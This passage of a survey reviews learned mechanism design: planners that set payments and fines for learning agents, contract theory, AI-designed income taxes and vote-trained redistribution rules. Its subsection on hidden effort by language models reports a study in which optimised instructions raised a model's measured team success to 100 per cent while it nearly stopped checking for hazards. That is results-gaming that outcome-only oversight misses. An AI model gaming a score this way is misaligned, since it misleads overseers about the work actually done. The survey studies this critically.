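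Public records can partly replace an official. They helped Vinitsky and colleagues' agents converge on a rule, and they can also make second-order free-riding visible. If a record shows only that an agent once refused to cooperate, that agent looks like a free rider. *CoopEval* notes that a fuller record, which also shows how the agent's partner had behaved before, can reveal that the agent was punishing someone. It can also expose players who always cooperate but leave the punishing to others, so that the group can treat them as offenders too. Punishing then keeps an agent from being treated as an offender itself, whereas in the example above B and C gained as much as A without giving anything up.

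Agents may not need sanctions to agree on what the rules are. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction (2024)*, agents infer the rules by watching how others behave. They can learn existing rules quickly, preserve them as the population changes, and converge on common rules when none exist at the start. But these agents comply with whatever rules they infer, so the experiments leave open why a selfish agent would obey.

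These replies address disagreement among the punishers but don't ensure that the rule is worth enforcing. A public record of agents punishing everyone who plants red would only help the group keep planting blue. In Köster and colleagues' game, the useful rule existed because the experimenters knew which berry was poisonous and marked the agents that ate it. They also rewarded the agents that punished offenders. Someone who chooses the rules and rewards their enforcement is already doing most of a planner's job, and could collect the fines directly.

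## Central planners that learn to pay and fine

A planner outside the game can set every player's payments and fines. This avoids several problems that arise when players try to change one another's incentives. No player can draft a contract that takes the whole gain or block a deal by refusing to sign, and none has to give up its own reward to punish a free rider. The planner can also count effects that players would leave out of a bargain, such as customers' losses when two sellers agree to keep prices high. But it needs money for bonuses or the power to collect fines, and it has to know how the players will respond.

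### What a planner has to spend

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) asked how little an outsider could pay to steer a game using only promises of payment that the players believe. The payments can depend on what all the players do, but the outsider can't fine anyone or change the rules. It pays nothing for promises tied to outcomes that don't occur.

In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow machine. An agent gets 6 for using the fast machine alone and 4 for using the slow one alone, and half as much if both pick the same machine. To get them to choose different machines, the outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast machine, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast machine is now dominant for agent 1, which gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 also picks it, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 doesn't. The slow machine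 is likewise dominant for agent 2. The agents therefore choose different machines, and the outsider pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

The k in k-implementation is the most that the planner has to pay when the players behave as intended. The lowest possible k for a single outcome is the sum of the most that each player could gain by departing from it alone. This sum is zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, and a player who departs from it alone gains 1, so the planner has to pay each player 1. The planner can promise each player 1 for cooperating if the other cooperates and 2 for cooperating if the other defects.

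| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

If the other player cooperates, a player now does equally well by cooperating or defecting. If the other defects, cooperating is better. A slightly larger bonus would break the tie. The planner has to promise the 2 even though it never pays it. If it rewarded only mutual cooperation, a player who expected the other to defect would still defect, and mutual defection would remain an equilibrium.

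The planner pays 2 units each time the game is played, which is as much as cooperation adds to the players' combined payoff. Fines are much cheaper because players who are deterred by a fine never pay it. But to use fines, the planner needs power over players who may never have agreed to them, whereas bonuses only require players to trust it to pay.

A planner's promises of payment can cost more when players are still learning. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together is already an equilibrium, so a planner could secure it for free by promising to compensate anyone who hunts alone. But learners will sometimes hunt alone and collect the compensation. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) works out how much money a planner needs if it can assume only that players have no regret in the long run, meaning that each player's average payoff ends up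 no worse than if it had always played the best single action in hindsight.

They proved that no fixed budget is enough for every length of play. Players who ignore payments worth B in total over T rounds lose at most B/T per round. This loss approaches zero as T grows, so they can stay in a bad equilibrium without long-run regret. But the budget can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In games where everyone moves once and at the same time, the bound on the average payment shrinks in proportion to T to the power −1/4, so playing sixteen times as many rounds halves it. The budget can grow this slowly only if the target is an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a planner that can't fine players has to pay each of them 1 in every round.

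### Anticipating the players' next step

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor built a planner that learns which payments and fines to set. Like a LIO agent, the planner predicts how its payments will change each player's next learning step, but it follows the gradient of welfare rather than the gradient of its own reward. It adjusts its payment rule η in the direction Σ β · (∂²Pᵢ/∂η∂θᵢ) · (∂W/∂θᵢ), where Pᵢ is player i's expected payment from the planner and W is welfare. As before, θᵢ is the player's policy and β is the size of its learning step.

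In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B loses 1 by cooperating and A gains 2, so total welfare rises by 1 and the planner raises B's reward for cooperating. Under LIO, A raises that reward twice as fast because it counts its own gain of 2 and ignores B's loss. If B lost 3 by cooperating instead of 1, the planner would discourage cooperation, but A would still encourage it as long as A lost almost nothing by giving the reward.

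Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on pairs of simple learners that initially cooperated a quarter of the time. Mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 3 and mutual defection gave each a reward of 1. The planner could change each player's reward by up to 3 in either direction. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
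|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner with outside money | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner that can only move reward between players | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner with outside money that estimates values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching off the planner with outside money | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner was penalized slightly for large payments, and it learned to keep them low by targeting outcomes that seldom occurred. It started by rewarding cooperation, which was rare at first. Once the players usually cooperated, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and fined defection instead. The amount it handed out per round then fell towards zero.

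When the planner was switched off, cooperation survived in the Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium, but collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it isn't. In Chicken, the outcome varied widely between runs. A temporary planner can therefore be enough when players only need help reaching a good equilibrium, but a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma needs a permanent one, even if it rarely has to intervene.

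The planner without outside money did worst in the Stag Hunt. It averaged 69.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 45.3 points, which is what seven nearly perfect runs and three failures would produce. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the planner needed to make mutual hunting more attractive and mutual foraging less so, which it can't do by moving reward between the players. But with these payoffs, a transfer of 1.5 from a lone forager to a lone hunter would have made hunting dominant, so a budget-balanced solution existed and the planner sometimes failed to find it.

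The fourth row suggests that planners may do worse in more realistic settings. Its planner had to estimate from play how each policy affected payoffs, while the other planners could calculate this exactly. It worked less well with the players' learning and paid out far more, averaging 3.31 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma compared with 0.77.

### Checking what the players have learned

Baumann and colleagues' planner estimates the effect of a learning step from the players' behaviour before they take it. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead let the players take the step and play a new episode with their updated policies. Their planner, MetaGrad, measures welfare in that episode and works backwards through the players' learning to calculate how different payments would have changed it. The gradient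 it uses is called a "meta-gradient" because it passes through the players' own learning process. MetaGrad can work back through several learning steps, although the experiments used only one. Its payment rule is a neural network whose inputs are the state of the world and everyone's actions, so it can also be used in worlds such as Cleanup.

The researchers first tried it in the Escape Room with five agents, two of whom had to pull the lever. MetaGrad learned to pay each lever-puller slightly more than 1. The total minus these payments was about 26, the best possible. Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives the same payment, because a lever-puller would gain 1 by staying where it was and the agents at the door have no reason to change. MetaGrad also reached the best possible total, about 40, with ten agents and five lever-pullers.

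An ordinary reinforcement learning planner succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the random seed the researchers had used to tune it. The planner evaluated each payment by welfare in the same episode, before the players had learned from the payment. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, MetaGrad paid one agent to clean while the other picked apples. Under the ordinary planner, both agents cleaned occasionally and then competed for the apples. The researchers also tried to extend Baumann and colleagues' method to games with several steps, but it became numerically unstable.

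Like LIO, MetaGrad needs access to the agents' policies and learning steps, or a model of each agent learned from its behaviour. Yang and colleagues also used MetaGrad to set income taxes in a simulated economy.

More recently, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, set aside how agents learn. They use one neural network to predict a game's equilibrium and train another to change the payoffs so that the predicted equilibrium improves. A game may have several Nash equilibria, and a small change in payoffs can make one disappear, so they use correlated equilibria or a looser version of them. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. They select the most random equilibrium of the chosen kind, which is unique and changes smoothly enough for the network to learn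 from.

One trained network can then set incentives for a whole class of games, with two to sixteen actions per player, whereas MetaGrad has to learn each game separately. However, the network's incentives work only if someone can write out the game's payoff table, which is impossible for a world like Cleanup, and if the players reach the predicted equilibrium.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

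So far the planner has been able to see what everyone did, but often it can see only the result. A company that hires a contractor may know whether the project succeeded but not how hard the contractor worked. The contractor puts in the effort and the company gets most of the benefit, so the contractor has a reason to do too little. This is moral hazard, which also arises in teams that share their output. In the terms of *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), the company is the principal and the contractor is the agent.

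*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends this problem to Markov games. At each step, the principal offers payments that depend on the outcome, and the agent then chooses an action that the principal can't see. Payments can't be negative, a condition known as limited liability.

In one example, an agent can either work, at a cost of 0.8, or do nothing. The chance of a good outcome is 90 per cent if the agent works and 10 per cent if it doesn't. A good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays b for a good outcome, the agent works as long as 0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, so b must be at least 1.

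| | Principal | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, agent does nothing | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Principal sees effort and pays 0.8 for it | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Principal sees only the outcome and pays 1 if it is good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Because effort is hidden here, the principal has to pay the agent an extra 0.1, since an idle agent might be lucky and collect the payment anyway. If the principal could fine the agent, it could recover the 0.1 by paying 0.9 for a good outcome and fining the agent 0.1 for a bad one. But the agent would then pay the fine one time in ten even though it had worked. A planner can set fines that nobody ever incurs only when it can tell bad conduct from bad luck.

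Repeating the task also tempts the principal to make threats it would not want to carry out. In a two-stage task, for example, the principal could threaten to pay nothing in the second stage if the first goes badly. This gives the agent an extra reason to work in the first stage, so the principal can offer 0.9 instead of 1 and expects to earn 1.04 over both stages instead of 1. But if the first stage goes badly despite the agent's effort, carrying out the threat hurts both of them. Ivanov and colleagues rule out such threats by looking for subgame-perfect equilibria. Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current contracts and the principal's best contracts given that response. In a game of T steps, it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds, because each round settles play one step further back from the end.

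They tested a learning version on randomly generated projects with ten levels of decisions. The principal earned within about 2 per cent of the best possible amount, although it recommended the right action in only about 90 per cent of states.

For several agents, they dropped hidden actions and changed the principal's goal to maximising the agents' welfare with the smallest possible payments. They tested this on a version of Coins in which an agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other agent's colour, so welfare is highest when each agent leaves the other's coins alone. On a 7-by-7 grid, the principal reached the best achievable welfare with payments of just over 30 per cent of the agents' total reward. New agents trained from scratch under these payments followed the principal's recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states. A simpler scheme with the same budget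 gave each agent a fixed share of the other's reward, but it led to much lower welfare because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

Surprisingly, the method did worse on a smaller 3-by-3 grid. The new agents found ways to earn 5 to 10 per cent more than they would have by following the recommendations, and welfare was no higher than under the simpler scheme. Ivanov and colleagues got good results only after adding extra payments, which they call nudging. When a planner pays the bare minimum, an agent is almost indifferent between following the recommendation and ignoring it, so a payment that is only slightly too low may change its behaviour.

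The right payment also depends on what the agent believes. If the agent in the example above thought that work succeeded only 70 per cent of the time, it would want at least 1.33 for a good outcome instead of 1. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal that has to infer the agent's model of the world before it can set a suitable contract.

### Hidden effort by language models

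Companies that buy work from AI agents already face a form of moral hazard. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a setting in which the agent privately chooses which language model to use and how much text the model may generate while reasoning, and the buyer sees only the result. The paper derives the best contract among those that pay in proportion to results. In simulations based on two question-answering benchmarks, simple learning programs for both sides settled close to the predicted behaviour.

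Language models differ in how they respond to incentives. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave a model the choice between earning 0.35 for itself and paying to find a hidden hazard that threatened its partner. Finding the hazard was worth 1 to the pair. At a search cost of 0.10, a selfish agent should search only if it receives more than 45 per cent of that reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like such an agent. Across nine search costs, it never searched when searching would leave it 0.05 worse off and always searched when it would be 0.05 better off.

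When its partners were scripted to always do their part, Anthropic's Fable 5 searched in 98 per cent of the cases where searching lowered its own payoff, even though it had correctly worked out which option would earn it more. A planner would waste money by paying it to search in that setting. But when Fable 5 played with a copy of itself and searching cost 0.15, it searched in less than 6 per cent of episodes, so a planner couldn't rely on it to search without payment.

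Malenfant also found a weakness in rewarding results alone. A program rewrote the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise that model's score, and team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent. But the model had almost stopped searching. The new instructions exploited the fact that the most attractive option in the game was always the hazardous one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. A principal that saw only the original results would have had no reason to suspect that the agents had almost stopped checking for hazards.

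### Planners that learn what the players want

Most of these planners start out knowing a good deal about the players' payoffs, but in recent work they learn those payoffs while setting incentives. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers games in which the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic. The planner varies its incentives at random, infers the players' preferences from their reactions, and reduces the variation as it learns. Its payments would balance exactly if it had full information. While it is learning they don't, but the average imbalance per step shrinks towards zero.

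Asking the players directly is harder, because they may lie. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, 2025) consider a planner that pays several people to label images without knowing the right labels or how skilled anyone is. It can judge each report only by comparing it with the others. A badly chosen payment may lead people to guess or lie, leaving the planner to learn from false data. Their planner therefore starts with payments generous enough to make honesty worthwhile under a wide range of possibilities, and cuts them as its estimates improve. Its total extra cost, compared with a fully informed planner, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only double it. They also prove that no planner can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

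This guarantee assumes that people care only about their pay in the current round. Someone who expected their answers to affect later pay might do better by misleading the planner. Baumann and colleagues' planner and MetaGrad are open to similar manipulation, as is LIO.

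## Learned taxation and redistribution

Baumann and colleagues and Yang and colleagues mostly trained planners to increase the players' combined reward. A government that taxes income usually wants to reduce inequality as well. These aims conflict because taking more from high earners and sharing it out makes incomes more equal but weakens the incentive to work, as sharing revenue does in a team. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to balance the two aims by setting income taxes in a simulated economy whose workers were also learning.

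### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a revised paper also called *The AI Economist*, expanded the experiment and named its world Gather-Trade-Build. In the basic version, four agents move about a 25-by-25 grid and gather wood and stone. With one unit of each, an agent can build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its building skill. Agents can also sell wood and stone to one another. Every action takes labour, and building takes ten times as much as moving or gathering. An agent's utility is

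u = (C^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins it holds, L is the labour it has done so far, and η is 0.23, which makes each extra coin worth slightly less than the one before.

The agents learned to specialise without being assigned roles. Those with little building skill gathered materials and sold them. The most skilled agent bought materials and built houses, and it worked and earned the most.

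An episode covers ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, which follow the US federal ones. Each rate applies only to the part of an agent's income within its bracket. At the end of the year, the planner collects the tax and divides it equally among all agents, which keeps the budget balanced. Agents with low incomes usually get back more than they paid. The planner sees what each agent owns and earns but not how skilled it is, so it can't tax skill directly, even though such a tax would raise money without discouraging work.

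Selfish agents ruin Harvest, but in this economy they produce the most coins when there are no taxes, so the planner's job is to improve how the coins are distributed without losing too many of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore used two measures of social welfare instead of simply adding up the agents' payoffs. One is equality times productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and equality runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same. If a tax raises equality from 0.4 to 0.6 and cuts production from 1,000 coins to 800, the product rises from 400 to 480. They call the other measure utilitarian, but it is a weighted average of the agents' utilities in which an agent with 50 coins counts four times as much as one with 200.

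### Training the workers and the planner together

Each change in taxes changes what the workers should do, and while the workers are still learning, low welfare may reflect their incompetence and not a bad tax. The researchers dealt with this by staggering the training:

1. The workers first learn without taxes. Labour costs start low and rise gradually, because a beginner facing the full costs would lose utility on almost everything it tried and might learn to do nothing.
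2. Taxes then come in, with the highest permitted rate rising from 10 to 100 per cent.
3. A bonus for randomness at first keeps the planner's tax rates highly random, so that the workers practise under many different schedules. The planner starts to optimise only as this bonus shrinks.

The workers can see the current tax rates, so one policy can handle many tax schedules, just as one policy handles many contracts in MOCA. When the planner changes the rates, the workers respond within the same episode, without further training. This probably explains why an ordinary reinforcement learning planner works here, although such a planner nearly always failed in Yang and colleagues' Escape Room.

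Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report in the journal version of *The AI Economist* that the planner failed to improve if its randomness fell too quickly, partly because poorly trained workers gave it misleading results. Even with the staggered training, social welfare swung widely at first. But repeated runs in the same world ended with similar tax schedules, which suggests that the planner was not just settling on whatever it tried early on.

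### The Saez formula

The most demanding comparison is with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Suppose a government slightly raises the marginal rate on a narrow band of income around some level z. Everyone who earns more than z pays a little more, and the government shares the money equally. If a coin in the hands of those people adds G to social welfare, compared with 1 for a coin shared among everybody, each coin transferred produces a gain of 1 − G. However, people within the band now keep less of any extra income, so they earn less, and the government loses the tax on what they no longer earn. At the best rate τ, the gain and the loss balance:

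τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a · e)

Here a measures how much income lies around z relative to the number of people above it. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1 per cent. The best rate is lower when people react more strongly to taxes. For example, if G is 0.4 and a is 2, the formula gives a rate of 26 per cent when e is 0.87 and 9 per cent when e is 3.

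In the four-agent world, Zheng and colleagues used a standard statistical method to estimate an elasticity of 0.87 from incomes and tax rates, but the tax formula produced the highest welfare when they set the elasticity, e, to about 3. They attribute much of the gap to trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, even though their own incomes never reached that bracket. The formula leaves out such effects because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't change anyone else's income.

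They also tested the planner in a simpler economy that meets this assumption, in which 100 agents each choose how much to work and nobody trades. The planner learned almost the same tax rates as the formula, and welfare did not differ significantly. Since theory gives the correct tax rates in this case, the result is good evidence that the training method works.

### How much the learned taxes gained

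Compared with no taxes, the planner in Zheng and colleagues' original experiment raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so the product of the two rose by about 31 per cent. On the same measure, it beat the second-placed Saez formula by 16 per cent and the US federal schedule by more. The planner's margins over Saez were smaller in the 2021 experiments.

| | Weighted utility | Equality times productivity |
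|---|---|---|
| Four agents | over 8% | over 12% |
| Ten agents | 2% | 8.6% |

One reason for the smaller margins may be that this time the researchers tried many elasticity values in the formula and used the best one for each measure. In 2020 they had relied on a statistical estimate.

The planner's larger margins over the Saez formula also come from measuring equality times productivity, which suits the formula less. Saez derived the formula to maximise a weighted sum of utilities. On weighted utility, which is closer to that purpose, the planner's advantage with ten agents was only 2 per cent. This is a real gain, but it hardly shows that a learned planner makes the theory obsolete.

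Four further worlds, called Split-World, each had ten agents separated by water that none could cross. Agents on one side could gather wood and stone, while agents on the other could gather only stone. The planner had the highest average score on both measures in all four worlds, and its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except one. The exception was its lead over the US federal schedule on equality times productivity in the world where the two agents of middling skill had access to wood. The federal schedule often did better than Saez on that measure, especially with ten agents, so comparing the planner only with Saez would overstate its advantage.

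The learned tax schedules don't look like those of any government. In the four-agent world, the planner set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above. Zheng and colleagues say that the environments are too complex to explain these rates intuitively. The planner still outperformed the baseline tax policies, even though high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

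### Whether people would respond in the same way

These gains depend on real workers responding to taxes as the simulated ones do. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by one of the AI Economist's creators, argues that implausible simulated workers will produce implausible policies. It points out that in the original study marginal rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. The least skilled agents still received more from the equal payments than they paid in tax, so the 80 per cent rate was less harsh than it sounds, but they kept little of any extra income.

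Zheng and colleagues defend their use of rational workers by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and people face them repeatedly, so they have both reason and opportunity to work out which choices benefit them most. They also argue that researchers can use simulation, but not past data, to predict how people would behave under a tax that no country has tried. The simulated workers relearn their behaviour under each new tax, whereas a forecast from historical data depends on old habits continuing.

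That is an advantage, but relearning shows only how agents with a particular utility function respond. Zheng and colleagues did not assume an elasticity, but they chose the labour costs and the value of extra money, which affect how strongly workers react. They set these partly to make the spread of incomes resemble that of the United States in 2018. Two economies with the same spread of incomes can still react very differently to a tax rise, and Tacchetti and colleagues note that optimal rates can range from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on the elasticity. Zheng and colleagues say that nobody should apply their conclusions to real economies.

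In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the learned schedules on people. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, and paid them a bonus of up to $10 based on their utility in the game. The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In a second batch of games, it beat the Saez schedule, the federal schedule and no taxes on weighted utility.

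This is encouraging, since nobody had retrained the planner for people. But the researchers had to divide the income thresholds by three because people produced less than the trained agents. They also switched off trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. Without trade, the experiment could not test whether the planner benefits from accounting for how one agent's taxes affect another's sales, which was supposed to be its main advantage over Saez. People also behaved differently from the trained agents, for instance by blocking others' access to resources or trapping them in corners.

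### Learning a rule from people's votes

Another approach is to train the planner on human behaviour. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this with an investment game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, and they also replaced a fixed measure of welfare with the players' votes. In this four-player public goods game, the pool grows by 60 per cent and the planner decides how to divide it. One player starts each round with 10 coins, and the other three each start with the same amount, between 2 and 10.

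Researchers already had three standard rules for redistribution. A strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same amount. A libertarian rule pays players in proportion to the coins they contributed, and a liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that they contributed. The table shows what each player ends up with if the richer player starts with 10 coins and the three poorer players start with 2 each and contribute both.

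| Rule | Richer player contributes 5: richer, each poorer | Richer player contributes nothing: richer, each poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 9.4, 4.4 | 12.4, 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 13.0, 3.2 | 10.0, 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 7.5, 5.0 | 10.0, 3.2 |

Only the libertarian rule gives the richer player a reason to contribute, but under that rule the poorer players gain nothing from the contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule would give the poorer players the most if the richer player contributed, but it discourages the richer player from doing so. In the experiments, the richer player's contributions declined over the rounds under the strict egalitarian rule, rose under the libertarian rule and stayed flat under the liberal egalitarian rule.

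Training a planner directly on people would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues first collected several thousand records of people playing the game. They trained neural networks to predict what a person would contribute next, and modelled votes by assuming that people tend to prefer the rule that pays them more relative to their starting coins. The planner then learned a rule that won as many of these simulated votes as possible. The researchers then tested the rule on new groups of people and used the results to improve the simulated players and retrain the planner.

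The rule it found is close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players receive almost nothing unless they contribute about half of their coins. This penalizes free riders, but the coins they lose go to the other players, whereas punishment between peers destroys coins.

Koster and colleagues tested the rule by having each group play ten rounds under it and ten under a rival rule, then vote on which to play again for money. A rule's chance of being chosen equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

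| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule did not hold at every level of starting inequality. When all players started with the same amount, the learned rule got 64.5 per cent of the vote, but under the greatest inequality it got 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from a tie.

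The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. Unlike the learned rule, they could draw on what they remembered of each player's behaviour in earlier rounds. But they responded less to contributions than the rule did, and in particular gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what they had.

The comparison with rational players is most relevant to the AI Economist. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner in the same way, except that its simulated players maximised their own returns instead of imitating people. It paid most of the pool to the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. When everyone started with the same amount, the two planners' rules were about equally popular. Rational players were a poor substitute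 for people in unequal groups, the groups that redistribution is meant to help. This weakens the case for assuming rational workers, as the AI Economist does, though the games are too different to show that its taxes would fail.

A planner that relies on imitations of people must predict how they would act under a new rule, but their behaviour under old rules may be a poor guide. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method, HCMD-zero, which starts with a random rule and alternates between collecting votes from people and retraining. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong human-designed rules. Starting with a random rule and revising it seven times is practical in an online game, but it would hardly be practical for a government setting taxes.

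A rule that wins votes can also neglect a minority. Most of these games have three poorer players and one richer player. However, the planner could not take everything from the richer player, because that player's contributions made up much of the pool.

### Language models as taxpayers

Language models can also simulate people, without needing records of how people have played. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up to 100 simulated workers written personas, each with a job, an age and opinions about tax. One is a 32-year-old founder of a small company who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers' skills follow a distribution fitted to US census data. At each step, workers choose how many hours to work, up to 100 a week, and each earns their skill multiplied by their hours. A planner sets the tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the workers.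 A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays both the workers and the planner.

The model has to improve during the simulation without retraining, using the record of past choices and results in its prompts. As in Gather-Trade-Build, the planner must give workers time to respond to its taxes. When a tax year lasted only 8 steps, welfare reached 62 per cent of the best possible, because the workers had too little time to adjust. With 128 steps it reached 90 per cent, and longer years brought no further gain.

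Some of the simulated workers care only about income and labour. Others also incur a penalty if the model, answering in character, classifies them as dissatisfied with their taxes. With this second type of worker and the seven US tax brackets, the planner raised welfare, weighted towards low earners, 93 per cent above its level under the US federal rates.

In Karten and colleagues' detailed results, Saez tax schedules outperform the planner's, although their abstract says the planner improves on Saez. With the opinionated workers, the schedule they label Saez raised welfare by 114 per cent over the federal rates, and a Saez schedule also outperformed the planner's when the workers cared only about income and labour. Both Saez schedules started from the planner's solution and improved on it, so they were not independent of it. The experiments show that a small language model can find a fairly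 good tax schedule by trial and error, and that a more systematic search around that schedule finds a better one.

The 93 per cent figure also partly reflects the workers' opinions of the taxes. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so high that a tax one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. One worker's utility began about 30,000 units below what its income and hours alone would have given, and the final taxes closed nearly all of that gap. A planner can therefore raise measured welfare a great deal by setting taxes that the workers approve of, even if nobody becomes much richer.

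Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner at the end of each year. In a group of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept their utility at about 8,000, while the third worker's was about a quarter lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good planner took office and drifted when a poor one did.

Personas make the workers sound more like people but do little to answer the objection about realism. The workers' incomes match census data because the researchers drew the workers' skills from it. Tax planning depends most on how people change their hours when taxes change, but Karten and colleagues did not compare the workers' responses with data on people. The prompts also supplied some of the workers' reasoning, including an example in which a worker is told that reducing its hours has lowered its utility and that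 it should therefore work more.

The objection has less force if the taxpayers are programs. Karten and colleagues point to software agents that already book tickets and trade cryptocurrencies, and a simulation of such agents can be useful even if they don't behave like people. But the simulation would have to use the same agents that the planner will tax, because results depend on the model. When only the model was changed, welfare rose from 90 per cent of the best possible level with Llama to 98 per cent with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

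## Do players who write their own side payments reach efficient outcomes?

A planner would have little to do if players could correct one another's incentives with their own payments. Many economists think they can, at least in principle, because of Coase's argument about the rancher and the neighbour. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list five conditions for that argument: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, free bargaining, knowledge of one another's preferences, and rational parties. Under these conditions the outcome should be efficient, meaning that welfare is as high as the game allows. Their experiment suggests that property rights have only a limited effect on efficiency, so people may not need all five conditions. Medema (2020) reports that economists still dispute how to state the theorem and how far it applies to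 real problems.

Players who write their own side payments can reach inefficient outcomes even without the bargaining costs and secrets that critics often point to. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) show this in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, using a model in which everyone knows all the payoffs and promises cost nothing to make. Before choosing their actions, the players simultaneously announce what they will pay one another for each combination of actions. Each promise binds the player who makes it and needs nobody's consent.

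### A pair of promises that does not hold

In Jackson and Wilkie's main example, two players each decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs a player 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second is worth another 3 to each.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an obvious fix is for each player to promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. A player gains 2 by holding back against a contributor, so a payment of 2 removes the temptation. The payment is worth making because the payer would lose 3 if the other player held back. With both promises in place, contributing is at least as good as holding back, whatever the other player does. If both contribute, the payments cancel and each gets 2.

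But A has a better reply to B's promise, which is to promise B 1.1 for every contribution either of them makes, including A's own.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Now A does better by not contributing, whatever B does. B can see this and contributes anyway, because a payoff of 0.1 is better than 0. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, B with 0.1 instead of 2, and welfare falls from 4 to 3.

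A's promise to pay for its own contribution cancels more than half of the 2 that B has offered A, so A no longer has a reason to contribute. If A still had one, B could hold back and let A contribute.

B could do the same to A, so the efficient pair of promises is not an equilibrium. The only equilibria in this game are inefficient ones in which the players choose their promises at random.

Earlier economists, including Joel Guttman and Hal Varian, found efficient outcomes in games like this one. Jackson and Wilkie attribute this result to the limited kinds of promise those economists allowed, such as payments in proportion to the other player's contribution. More freedom to write promises can therefore lower welfare. However, Haupt and colleagues found that a richer set of contracts raises welfare when only one player proposes them.

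### What each player can secure alone

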